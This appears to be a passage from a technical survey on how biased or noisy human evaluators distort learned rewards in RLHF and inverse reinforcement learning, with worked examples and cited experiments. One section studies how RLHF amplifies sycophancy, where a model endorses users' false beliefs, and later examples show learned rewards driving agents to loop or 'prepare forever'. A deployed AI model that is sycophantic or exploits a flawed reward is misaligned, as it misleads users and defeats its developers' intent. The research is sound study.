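A bias can survive averaging even if most evaluators don't have it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, write p₀ for the share of labels that would favour an answer without the bias, f for the fraction of labels the bias affects, and δ for the change in that share among the affected labels. The overall share is then p₀ + fδ. Collecting more labels under the same conditions does not reduce fδ.

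In the length example, δ is 0.147. If half of the evaluators have the bias, the long answer wins 45% of the time and the learned gap is −0.20, which has the right sign but is less than half the true size. The order reverses once more than 83% of evaluators have the bias. Biases in opposite directions largely cancel, as with the randomized screen positions. If half of the evaluators add 0.6 to the long answer and half subtract 0.6, the learned gap is −0.46.

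Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk discuss biases that come from shared working conditions. They suggest that evaluators under prolonged strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation, especially on prompts about distress or loneliness. This hypothesis is untested. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and little of it concerns people who rank chatbot answers. The numbers in their calculations are illustrative.

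Their arithmetic applies to any shared bias, though. In one example, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and labels within a group have a correlation of 0.1. The Kish design effect, a standard formula from survey statistics, gives 1 + (200 − 1) × 0.1 = 20.9. Dividing 1,000 by 20.9 shows that the raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

The correlation leaves the shift fδ unchanged but makes it harder to detect. If the bias affects 20% of labels and moves each affected share by 15 points, the overall shift is 3 points. The standard error of a share near 50% is 1.6 points with 1,000 independent raters and 7.2 points with 48, so the shift would be too small to detect in the clustered sample. Screening for agreement doesn't help, because raters who share a bias tend to agree.

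### What optimization does to the bias

Training under a KL penalty multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(gap/λ), where the gap is the difference in their learned rewards. The length bias adds 0.6 to the long answer's gap, which multiplies its odds by a further exp(0.6/λ), or about 1.8 at λ = 1 and about 400 at λ = 0.1.

Here is how often the optimized model would give the long answer if the starting model gave each answer half the time:

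| Error in the labels | Evaluators pick the long answer | Learned gap | Long answer at λ = 0.1 | Long answer at λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | −0.50 | 0.7% | about 0% |
| 20% random flips | 42.7% | −0.30 | 4.9% | about 0% |
| Length bias | 52.5% | +0.10 | 73% | 99% |
| Both | 51.5% | +0.06 | 65% | 95% |

Lowering λ undoes the effect of the random flips, just as it compensates for careless evaluators with a low β. When the labels have a length bias, lowering λ makes the result worse. Raising λ limits the damage from the bias but also limits how much the model learns about quality.

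Even a slight bias can matter at low λ. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk shift a pair from a 50–50 split to 53% in favour of one answer, which changes the learned reward gap by 0.12. At λ = 0.1, that change multiplies the favoured answer's odds by 3.3.

Best-of-N sampling draws N answers and returns the one with the highest learned reward, so it depends only on the ranking. If the starting model gives the long answer half the time, best-of-16 returns that answer practically every time under the length bias, even though the learned gap is only 0.1, and practically never under the random flips.

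### When training amplifies agreement

The same mechanism can make a chatbot more sycophantic, meaning more likely to endorse a user's false belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Let p be the starting model's chance of agreeing with a false belief in a given prompt. For the exact solution under a KL penalty, they prove that

change in the chance of agreeing = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z,

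where m₁ is the average of exp(reward/λ) over the starting model's agreeing answers, m₀ is the average over its correcting answers, and Z is the average over all its answers. The formula works for any yes-or-no property. In the length example at λ = 0.1, with the short answer's reward set to zero, it gives 0.25 × (2.72 − 1)/1.86 = 0.23, which takes the long answer from 50% to 73%.

Shapira and colleagues conclude from the factor p(1 − p) that training hardly amplifies agreement if the starting model is already confident in the facts. This holds only while m₁ is moderate, because at a low λ even a very rare answer can become dominant if its learned reward is high enough.

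When λ is large, whether training increases or reduces agreement depends only on whether agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones, but when λ is small, a few extreme rewards can determine the direction. Suppose every correcting answer has a reward of 0, while 99% of agreeing answers have −0.5 and 1% have +3. Agreeing answers have the lower average, and at λ = 1 training reduces agreement from 50% to 44%. At λ = 0.5, the few answers with a reward of +3 outweigh the others, and training raises agreement from 50% to 81%.

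Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward gap to evaluators. They average the log-odds that evaluators prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one over all such pairs, weighting each pair by how often the starting model gives those answers. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the evaluators, agreeing answers have a higher average learned reward than correcting ones exactly when this average is positive.

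An agreeing answer can win most of its comparisons with corrections and still have the lower average reward. If it wins 60% of the time against each of nine corrections but only 1% of the time against a tenth, excellent one, it wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are −0.09, which puts its reward below the corrections' average.

The result holds even if the reward model's fit to the evaluators' choices is somewhat inexact. If all the true and fitted choice probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and the fitted ones are off by 1 percentage point on average, average log-odds above 0.11 still guarantee a positive reward gap.

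This condition concerns an increase over the starting model, but a bias can do harm without causing one. If evaluators added only 0.1 per 100 tokens in the length example, the learned gap would be −0.2, and training at λ = 0.1 would cut the long answer's probability from 50% to 12%. Training on the true reward would cut it to 0.7%. A test for amplification would miss this harm because the long answer still becomes less likely than it was at the start.

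Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's mistaken belief. They added such a belief, for example a tentative wrong answer, to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each prompt, and scored them with the models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made the selected answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

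These experiments support the step from reward to behaviour, but they don't test the step from evaluators to reward. A reward model may score a false answer highly because it fails to recognize the error, even if it hasn't learned the evaluators' bias. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, since that person may share the mistaken belief.

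### Experiments with injected label errors

Most experiments on label errors use errors that favour no particular feature. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) simulated evaluators with random flips, Boltzmann noise, or a normally distributed error added to each answer's reward. They trained summarization and dialogue models on the resulting labels. They found that all three kinds of error did similar harm at equal error rates, and concluded that the rate matters rather than the type. This conclusion does not extend to a cue bias, because none of the three kinds consistently favours answers with a certain feature.

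The harm grew faster at high error rates. Ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate over the starting model by less than ten points when the error rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. This may be because flips at rate ε multiply the distance of each choice probability from 50% by 1 − 2ε, so the number of labels needed to rank a close pair grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)². Ranking such a pair takes about 3 times as many labels at 20% flips than with no flips, 25 times as many at 40% and 100 times as many at 45%.

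Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a related result for direct preference optimization and similar methods. They model prompts as two clusters with opposite preferred responses. If the clusters are well separated, the error on new prompts stays near zero for flip rates up to a limit just below 50%. The gap between this limit and 50% shrinks in proportion to √(log N/N), where N is the number of labels, so it is about 8 times smaller with 100,000 labels than with 1,000. The theorem assumes that flips are equally likely in both clusters. A cue bias would violate this assumption and move the learned boundary, no matter how many labels were collected.

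One recent experiment seems to point the other way. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained reward models on seven-level ratings, from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better), and corrupted 25% to 100% of the labels in two ways. They call one "systematic shift noise" and the other random label noise. These are the average scores on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models rank answers correctly, where the uncorrupted model scored 0.843:

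| Labels corrupted | Shifted by one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.532 |

The shifts moved each affected label up or down with equal probability, whatever the answers looked like, so they were not systematic in the sense that matters here. An affected rating of +2 became +1 or +3 equally often, and its average stayed at +2. Only ratings at the ends of the scale changed on average, and those moved towards the middle. Random replacement erased the original rating and moved a +2 by 2.3 levels on average. Both kinds of error are unrelated to any cue, and random replacement, which destroyed more information, clearly did more harm, as the derivation predicts.

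Afsharrad and colleagues attribute the stable scores to their method's learned thresholds, the reward gaps at which the rating moves from one level to the next. These thresholds could compensate for a habit that depends only on the rating, such as exaggerating every preference. They can't compensate for a cue bias that shifts the rating one level toward the longer answer, because the same true gap then produces different ratings depending on which answer is longer.

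In the experiment, which had 8,677 training examples, replacing half of the labels at random caused a substantial loss, even though such errors would average out in a large enough dataset. Heavy random noise can also do more harm than a mild bias. Suppose a bias of 0.3 reduces the gap in the length example from its true value of −0.5 to −0.2. With 101 labels, the majority picks the wrong answer 16% of the time, compared with 31% when there is no bias but 40% of labels are flipped at random.

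A predictable departure from perfect choice is not always harmful. In *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), simulated teachers compared short clips of robots. Some skipped pairs in which both clips were poor, and others declared a tie when the clips were nearly equal. These errors are structured, but they never rank the worse clip higher. Robots trained on these labels did fairly well, and on a difficult walking task they did better than robots trained by a teacher who always picked the better clip. Robots trained by teachers with Boltzmann noise or a 10% flip rate often performed poorly.

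Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to structured error by making label flips depend on the pair of clips being compared. In one condition, they flipped labels where the reward model in training was least certain, and used a training method designed to filter out uniform noise. With 40% of labels flipped, a simulated cheetah's final score was 2, against 309 with uniform flips. With 30% flipped, a simulated walker scored 498, against 363 with uniform flips. Results varied widely over the five runs, so the walker's higher score may be due to chance, but the cheetah's drop is too large for that. A flip reverses the label whichever clip was better, so these conditions test errors concentrated on certain pairs rather than a consistent bonus for a feature.

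The location of errors can matter more than their number. In another test, Li and colleagues used a small vision-language model as the teacher for balancing a pole on a cart. The teacher chose wrongly in 46% of comparisons, yet the system trained on its choices scored −201, while one trained with uniform flips at the same rate scored −2,237 (higher is better). Most of the teacher's mistakes were on nearly identical images, where a wrong choice does little harm.

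Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found the opposite for language. Wu trained two reward models on HH-RLHF with 30% of the labels swapped. Swapping labels on the closest pairs nearly destroyed the learned preferences, while swapping them on the clearest pairs left the preferences largely intact. This result is hard to reconcile with a simple linear reward whose gaps follow a normal distribution, where swapping the clearest 30% would reverse the learned weights and swapping the closest 30% would only weaken them slightly. Both studies show that errors at the same rate can do very different amounts of harm, but together they don't settle whether errors on close pairs or clear ones are worse.

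Wu also found that random errors can make a reward model depend more on surface features. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels, 0.22 with 10% random swaps and 0.29 with 30%. At 50%, where the labels contained no information about quality or length, the correlation was still 0.15, so some of the preference for length must come from the network or its training rather than from evaluators. The derivation doesn't predict these results, because it assumes a flexible model and unlimited data. With limited data, random errors can weaken what a reward model learns about quality more than they weaken its tendency to score by length.

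## Myopia, optimism and other planning errors in demonstrations

A planning error changes how people work out the consequences of an action, so its effect depends on their current situation and what could follow from it, whereas a cue bias adds the same bonus wherever the cue appears. Planning errors especially affect learning from demonstrations, because a program that learns this way has to model how the demonstrator plans.

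### Biases as changes to one equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, write the common planning errors as changes to the Bellman equation. For a perfect planner, the value of a state s is

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r + γV(s′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, P is the probability of each, and r is the reward for the move. Softening the "max" gives a Boltzmann-rational person. The other errors change the discounting, the probabilities, the rewards or the way they add up:

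| Error | What changes | Effect of the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Low discount factor | γ is below its true value | Near 0, only the next reward counts |
| Short horizon | The person looks only h steps ahead | At h = 1, only the next reward counts |
| Hyperbolic discounting | r + γV(s′) becomes (r + V(s′)) / (1 + kV(s′)) | Higher k favours early rewards |
| Optimism | Good outcomes seem more likely | Negative values give pessimism |
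| Illusion of control | Each P becomes Pⁿ, rescaled to sum to one | Above n = 1, likely outcomes seem nearly certain |
| Loss aversion | Gains count as log(1 + gain), losses as −c × log(1 + loss) | Higher c makes losses loom larger |
| Attention to extremes | r + γV(s′) becomes the larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV(s′) | Near α = 1, only the best moment counts |

For a short horizon, the person starts from V₀ = 0 and applies the equation h times:

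Vₖ(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r + γVₖ₋₁(s′)], for k = 1 to h.

Anything more than h steps away has no influence at all. An optimist uses the ordinary equation with distorted probabilities:

P′(s′) is proportional to P(s′) × exp(η[r + γV(s′)]), where η sets the strength of the optimism.

Suppose a step across ice leads to a reward of 4 with probability 80% and into a hole worth −10 with probability 20%, so the step is worth 1.2 on average. At η = 0.1, the person puts the risk of falling at 6% and values the step at 3.2. At η = −0.1, the person puts the risk at 50%, values the step at −3.0, and refuses it. A program that assumes the person's beliefs are accurate will infer from the refusal that the reward is smaller or the hole is worse than it really is.

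Different errors can produce the same choice. An illusion of control with n = 2 also lowers the perceived risk of falling, to 6%. But on a long shot, such as a 20% chance of winning 4 and otherwise nothing, optimism at η = 0.1 raises the perceived chance of winning to 27%, while the illusion of control lowers it to 6%.

Hyperbolic discounting, unlike ordinary impatience, makes people reverse their own plans. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example, in which people typically prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but some of them take the $100 once the thirty days have passed. Dividing each amount by 1 + 0.2 × days of delay reproduces the switch. In advance, the $110 is worth 15.3 and the $100 is worth 14.3, but on the day they are worth 91.7 and 100. An exponential discounter applies the same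 factor to the extra day both times, so the order never changes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that earlier work on how far behaviour determines a reward covered only exponential discounters, and extends it to hyperbolic and other kinds.

### A prize beyond the horizon

A simple example shows how myopia corrupts a learned reward. A person stands in a row of eight cells, with a coin worth 1 two steps to the left and a prize worth 4 five steps to the right. Reaching either one ends the walk, the person cannot turn back, and there is no discounting. Because the person plans only four steps ahead, going right appears to be worth nothing and going left 1, so they go left every time.

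A program watches these walks. It knows the value of the coin and considers three equally likely values for the prize. It assumes a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 who can plan the whole route:

| Value of the prize | Assumed chance of going left | Belief after one walk | Belief after five walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 99% | 56% | 82% |
| 0 | 73% | 41% | 18% |
| 4 (true) | 5% | 3% | 0.00002% |

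The person never considered the prize, but the program infers that the person dislikes it. A robot that acts on this inference will take the person to the coin and lose 3 of the 4 available units. A program with the correct horizon would leave all three probabilities at one third, because a person who plans four steps ahead goes left whatever the prize is worth. Its log loss would stay at 1.1, while the Boltzmann program's is 3.6 after one walk and 15.4 after five.

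The assumed β determines how fast the error grows. A single walk produces a log loss of 31 at β = 10, while at β = 0.1 it only lowers the program's belief in the true value from 33% to 27%. A low β therefore limits the error from each walk, but the program still updates in the wrong direction, and more walks increase the error.

### What the wrong planner costs

Chan and colleagues measured this effect in simulation, where they could choose both the bias and the true reward. They generated 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Every action led to one of two next states with random probabilities. Three of the states gave rewards, each with four possible values, which made 64 candidate rewards. A program was given 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and computed the exact probability of each candidate. A program that learned nothing from the behaviour would give all 64 candidates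 equal probability, for a log loss of ln 64, or about 4.16.

When the program assumed Boltzmann choice with β = 10 but the person had one of the other biases, inference could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. Whether the program modelled the person correctly mattered far more than which bias the person had. A gridworld example works like the row of cells. A person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward, and the Boltzmann program infers that the distant one cannot be much better.

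A program with the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than the Boltzmann program. So did one with the wrong kind of myopia, which assumed a low discount factor when the person had a short horizon, or the reverse. The row of cells example suggests why this is often but not always true. If the person's horizon is four, a program that assumes three still correctly infers nothing about the prize, but one that assumes five treats the prize as part of the person's calculation and makes the same mistake as the Boltzmann program.

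These simulations probably overstate what a careful developer would lose. Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10 instead of fitting it, and Ghosal and colleagues later found that fitting β recovers part of the loss under some of the same biases. Log loss can also exaggerate the practical harm.

### Why biased behaviour can reveal more

Chan and colleagues found that a program that knows a person's bias exactly can learn more about the reward from that person's behaviour than from a perfectly rational person's. Given enough data, this was true for at least one strength of every type of bias except loss aversion. With 30 steps, strong optimism was the most informative. Next came the illusion of control at n = 0.1, where people treat all outcomes as almost equally likely and so underrate their control, followed by Boltzmann noise with β = 10.

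Behaviour is informative about the reward when it varies with the reward, but optimal behaviour is often the same for different rewards. The gridworld is a five-by-five sheet of slippery ice where two cells give rewards and some cells are holes worth −10. Suppose one reward is 4 and the other is either 0 or 1. A rational person takes the long way round a hole to reach the 4 in both cases. A person who plans only five steps ahead heads for the smaller reward when it is worth 1 but not when it is worth 0, so their path distinguishes the two cases.

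Optimism can have the same effect. Near a hole, a rational person backs away regardless of which of the two cells holds the larger reward, while an optimist takes the risk and moves towards the larger reward.

Chan and colleagues also prove that the difference can be as large as possible. If one action is worth 0 and another is worth some positive whole number, a rational person always picks the second and so reveals nothing about its value. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time if it is worth 1, 88% if it is worth 2 and 95% if it is worth 3, so the program can infer the value from the frequency. This works only if the program is already given β, and it can take many observations, because the frequencies get closer together as the value rises.

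The driving experiment tested the idea in a more realistic setting. A simulated driver tries to merge into a lane between two slower cars while keeping to a target speed. The driver replans at every moment over a horizon of 3, 5 or 7 steps, and the program knows the horizon. One method weighed four candidate rewards, which differed only in the importance of speed. A second method searched for the best-fitting reward weights:

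| Horizon | Log loss, four candidates | Similarity of fitted weights to true ones | Return from the fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

With four candidates, a program that learned nothing would have a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386, so watching the driver with the longest horizon taught the program almost nothing. This driver merged in much the same way under all four rewards. At horizon 3, the log loss is about what a program would get by ruling out half the candidates. Among drivers with short horizons, those who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake, and the rest merged.

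Short horizons also do better in the last two columns, but less clearly. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights, so 1 means they point in the same direction. Return is the true reward from optimizing the fitted weights, scaled so that 1 is the best possible drive and 0 is driving straight ahead at constant speed. At horizon 7 the weights were badly wrong, but the resulting drive still scored 0.856. The best return came at horizon 5, not 3. Chan and colleagues also started the search from the true weights to keep it from getting stuck, which makes recovery look easier than it would be in practice.

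A developer can benefit from this only if they know the bias precisely. The short-sighted driver's behavior is informative about the reward, but it is still bad driving, so a system that copied it instead of inferring the reward would also go off the road.

### Learning the bias from data

Behaviour alone cannot separate a person's reward from their planning process, which is a problem for a developer who would rather learn both than risk the harm of assuming the wrong model of planning. Shah and colleagues, citing a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann, explain that any behaviour is compatible with any reward if the planner can be arbitrary, since one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. Someone who perfectly maximizes a reward also acts exactly like someone who perfectly minimizes its negative.

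Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and each of their two methods adds a further assumption. The first assumes that the person's rewards on some tasks are known. It learns the planner from those tasks and uses it to infer rewards on the others. The second needs no known rewards but assumes that the person is close to optimal. It starts with a planner trained to imitate optimal behaviour, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

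The planner was a neural network whose layers imitate repeated Bellman updates. Shah and colleagues tested it on 14-by-14 grids with seven rewards, using 8,000 demonstrations from each simulated person. The simulated people were optimal, myopic, overconfident or underconfident about where a move would take them, or naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. Naive discounters fail to foresee that a small nearby reward will tempt them, while sophisticated ones take a longer and riskier path to avoid the temptation. Each type also had a noisy version that chose actions by the Boltzmann rule.

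For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same network on simulated optimal or Boltzmann-rational people and kept it fixed. They also replaced the network with a nearly exact calculation that assumed an optimal person. The score is the true reward from planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The averages cover all twelve types:

| Simulated person | Network, assumed optimal | Network, assumed Boltzmann | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, no rewards known | Exact planner, assumed optimal |
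|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Naive hyperbolic | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Noisy, no other bias | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Noisy and naive | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Noisy and overconfident | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |

Learning the planner helped on average, most of all for noisy hyperbolic discounters when the program knew some rewards. For people who acted without noise, it did about as well as assuming optimality with the same network.

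For all five noiseless biased types, the exact planner, which ignored the bias, beat both learning methods. Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning biases is small compared with the loss from using a network to approximate planning. That loss reflects the networks of 2019, and better ones would shrink it.

Ignoring noise did far more harm in these grids than ignoring bias. A program that assumed perfect choice recovered less than 10% of the reward from a person whose only error was Boltzmann noise. Shah and colleagues suggest that bias does less harm in this task because a program needs to find only the best cell, and most of the biased people eventually walk there and stay. Myopic people may never reach it, and the exact planner did worse on them than on any other noiseless type.

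The experiments also show that predictive accuracy can be a misleading guide to how well a model has inferred rewards. One variant trained the planner and the rewards together from scratch, while another first made the planner optimal. For the optimal person, the first variant predicted 72% of moves in new grids and the second predicted 64%, but the first variant's inferred reward was worth 2.6% of the maximum, compared with 88.5% for the second. The exact planner predicted only 26% of moves, partly because several moves are often equally good, but it recovered 98.1% of the reward.

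More recent work assumes a particular kind of bias and infers its strength. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) models people who act sensibly on a faulty memory. In its simulated maze, a person sees an object in one room and must then walk to the matching exit. At each step, the person forgets each sighting with some fixed probability. With perfect memory, the person takes one look and leaves. At a forgetting rate of 0.7, the person goes back to check, and at a rate of 1, the person guesses an exit without looking. A program that assumed perfect memory could mistake the person who guesses for someone who doesn't care which exit is right.

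Zhu and colleagues' program estimated the forgetting rate from the person's moves, and cut its error by 90% within 45 steps. Some rates, such as 0.4 and 0.6, were hard to tell apart early on because they led to similar actions. The researchers also gave the program the maze, the form of the forgetting and the person's goal, so the experiment shows that a bias can be inferred when the reward is known, which is the easier half of the problem.

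Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) did something similar for attention in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*. A driver who fails to notice a cyclist and one who doesn't mind passing close may steer identically, and standard inverse reinforcement learning allows only the second explanation. The researchers inferred the attention patterns of simulated drivers in traffic scenes from Waymo's public dataset. Neither project tested its inferences on real people.

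### Errors that stay the same from day to day

The Boltzmann model treats each choice as an independent draw, so it assumes that a person who errs today is no more likely to make the same error tomorrow. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) illustrates the problem with a commuter who has taken route A for four days although route B is shorter. Given the reward, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B for the fifth day.

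Their alternative applies the exponential formula to policies, complete rules for what to do in every situation:

P(policy) is proportional to exp(β × expected return of the policy).

A person draws one policy and keeps it, and good policies are more likely to be drawn than bad ones. Someone who draws a slightly bad policy repeats its mistakes, so a program can learn those mistakes from the person's behavior.

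Repeated choices provide less evidence about a person's reward when they come from habit. Suppose β = 2 and the program considers two rewards, one under which A is better by 1 and one under which B is. The ordinary Boltzmann model treats each day on route A as a separate choice that multiplies the odds in favour of A by 7.4, so after four days they are about 3,000 to 1. If the person chose a habit once and stuck to it, the four days amount to one choice and the odds are 7.4 to 1. A program using the ordinary model can therefore assign a wrong reward a probability close to 1 because of a single bad habit.

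Laidlaw and Dragan tested their policy model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann model predicted players' next actions no better than random guessing, even though it was given the true reward. The policy model did nearly as well as a network trained on recordings of other people, and it adapted to each player within a game of less than three minutes. Systems trained to cooperate with the policy model worked better with a simulated human partner than systems trained with the Boltzmann model.

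Laidlaw and Dragan expect better predictions to lead to better reward inference, but they leave testing this to future work. Shah and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because the variant that predicted moves best recovered almost none of the reward. The Overcooked result is stronger evidence against the Boltzmann model than for better reward inference, since the model failed to explain the players' behaviour even when given the right reward.

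### Reward so far or quality of decisions

Planning also matters when evaluators compare short clips of behaviour instead of giving demonstrations. A clip stops before the task is over, and the evaluator may or may not consider what would happen next. The usual assumption is that people compare partial return, the sum of the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how much each clip's decisions gave up compared with the best possible ones. They call this amount regret. The name "segment regret" avoids confusion here with the reward lost by optimizing a wrong learned reward. If actions have certain outcomes,

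segment regret = V(start) − [rewards in the clip + V(end)].

Suppose a vehicle receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches its goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts a 50–50 split. Their regrets are 0 and 4, because the vehicle in the second clip has taken two steps in the wrong direction and needs two more to undo them. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

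Knox and colleagues taught people the rewards in a delivery game and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. The average loss was 0.69 for coin-flipping, 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.57 for the segment regret model, which correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the choice a person made. The regret model therefore fits better but still leaves most of the variation unexplained. Both models led to nearly optimal driving with about 180 comparisons or more, but the regret model did so more often with about 20 to 90.

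Partial return has a further weakness in tasks that can end early. Adding 2 to the reward for every step does not change how clips of equal length compare. But in the example, it changes the reward per step from −1 to +1, so the best plan is never to reach the goal.

If people judge by segment regret but the program assumes they judge by partial return, the program learns the optimal advantage function, which is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for any other. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, prove that using this function as a reward leaves optimal behaviour unchanged, because the best achievable total is 0 and only the best actions achieve it.

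The result depends on those zeros being exact. If the scores of the best actions around some loop add up to slightly more than 0, an agent can circle forever. If every loop adds up to less than 0, the agent hurries to end the task even when it should continue. In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues compared treating the learned function as a reward with taking the highest-scoring action at each step. Performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of them the loop totals correctly predicted which method would do better. Adding clips that continue past the end of the task, with zero reward, moved the scores closer to their correct values.

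Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about a similar evaluator, who judges a clip by its rewards plus the value of the state where it ends. Their example has three states. An agent waits in the first for no reward, passes through a preparation state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large reward, and then returns to waiting. If the goal's reward is 100 and the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the waiting state at each step, repeating the cycle earns 0.97 per step on average.

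If evaluators compare moves from the same state and the program assumes partial return, the learned reward equals the value of each state. Relative to waiting, that is 97 for preparation and 99 for the goal. The agent can stay in the preparation state indefinitely, and the learned reward makes this worth 97 per step, compared with about 2 for the full cycle. It therefore prepares forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. A smaller error, such as a learned reward of 5 for preparation instead of −1, has the same effect in this example.

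The evaluators in the two papers choose in nearly the same way, but the outcomes differ because the learned rewards take different forms. The optimal advantage is defined for an action in a state, so it can subtract the value of the agent's current state. Staying in the preparation state then scores −1.97, a penalty of 1 plus the 0.97 lost by delaying the next cycle, and moving on scores 0. Marklund and colleagues let the reward depend only on the state, which rules out this subtraction, so the agent collects the same anticipated value again at every step.

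A program that correctly models how evaluators choose can infer their goals even when their beliefs about the future are wrong. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) shows this for evaluators who choose by reward plus anticipated value.

Which rule people follow also depends on how developers ask. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, trained people to use either partial return or segment regret, and both groups moved towards the rule they had learned. When people then judged clips from a new game, only the training in partial return carried over, perhaps because segment regret was more tiring to apply.

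The distinction currently has little practical effect for chatbots that learn from comparisons of single answers. Knox and colleagues show that the standard procedure follows from either assumption, because it uses the learned score only to choose the next answer. The distinction would matter for a system that added up scores over a long conversation.

### When myopia is itself a kind of noise

All of these models treat myopia as a fixed feature of how a person plans. Some economists argue that much apparent impatience comes from the difficulty of valuing delayed rewards. Enke and Graeber propose in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* that people who are unsure how to weigh a delay treat different delays as partly alike.

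Misjudging delays can make steady discounting look hyperbolic. Suppose someone's true discount rate is 1% a month, but they treat every delay as the average of its real length and 12 months. They treat a one-month delay as 6.5 months, which lowers the reward's value by 6.3% and makes them look very impatient. They treat a 24-month delay as 18 months, which gives an apparent discount rate of 0.75% a month, so over long periods they look more patient than they are.

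In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) tested this explanation with choices about money. The hyperbolic pattern was stronger in people whose choices were inconsistent or who felt unsure of them, and it grew when the researchers made the task more complex. It also appeared almost unchanged in tasks where the reward shrank by repeated discounting but was paid immediately, so impatience cannot explain the pattern there. In an earlier version of the work, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023) found that ignoring these effects of complexity severely inflates estimates of how strongly people favour the present.

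This blurs the line between scalar noise and structured error. The uncertainty arises when a person judges the delay, before comparing the options, and it produces a predictable bias towards early rewards. Even if the error originates in noise, it is structured in the sense that no value of β can reproduce this bias.

The origin of the impatience still matters when a developer applies a fitted bias to a new task. If the impatience is a stable trait, a discount factor fitted on one task should hold on another. If it comes from the complexity of the task, a value fitted on a hard task will overstate the same person's myopia on an easy one, which would undermine the assumption of Shah and colleagues that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. The evidence concerns money and delays of weeks or months, so it is unclear how much of a driver's short-sightedness comes from complexity.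 A test could make the same decision easier, for instance by displaying the total value of each route. This should reduce myopia that comes from noisy valuation, but not a real preference for early rewards.

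## How wrong an evaluator model can be before the reward fails

Every evaluator model is wrong to some degree, so a developer needs to know whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. Some researchers have proved that an arbitrarily small error in the model can ruin the learned reward, while others have found that the reward improves steadily as the model does.

### A tiny mismatch that ruins the reward

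Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one result of each kind. They measure error in the model by the KL divergence between the true and assumed choice probabilities, and error in the reward by the squared distance between the fitted and true reward parameters. The fitted parameters are the ones that make the observed actions most probable.

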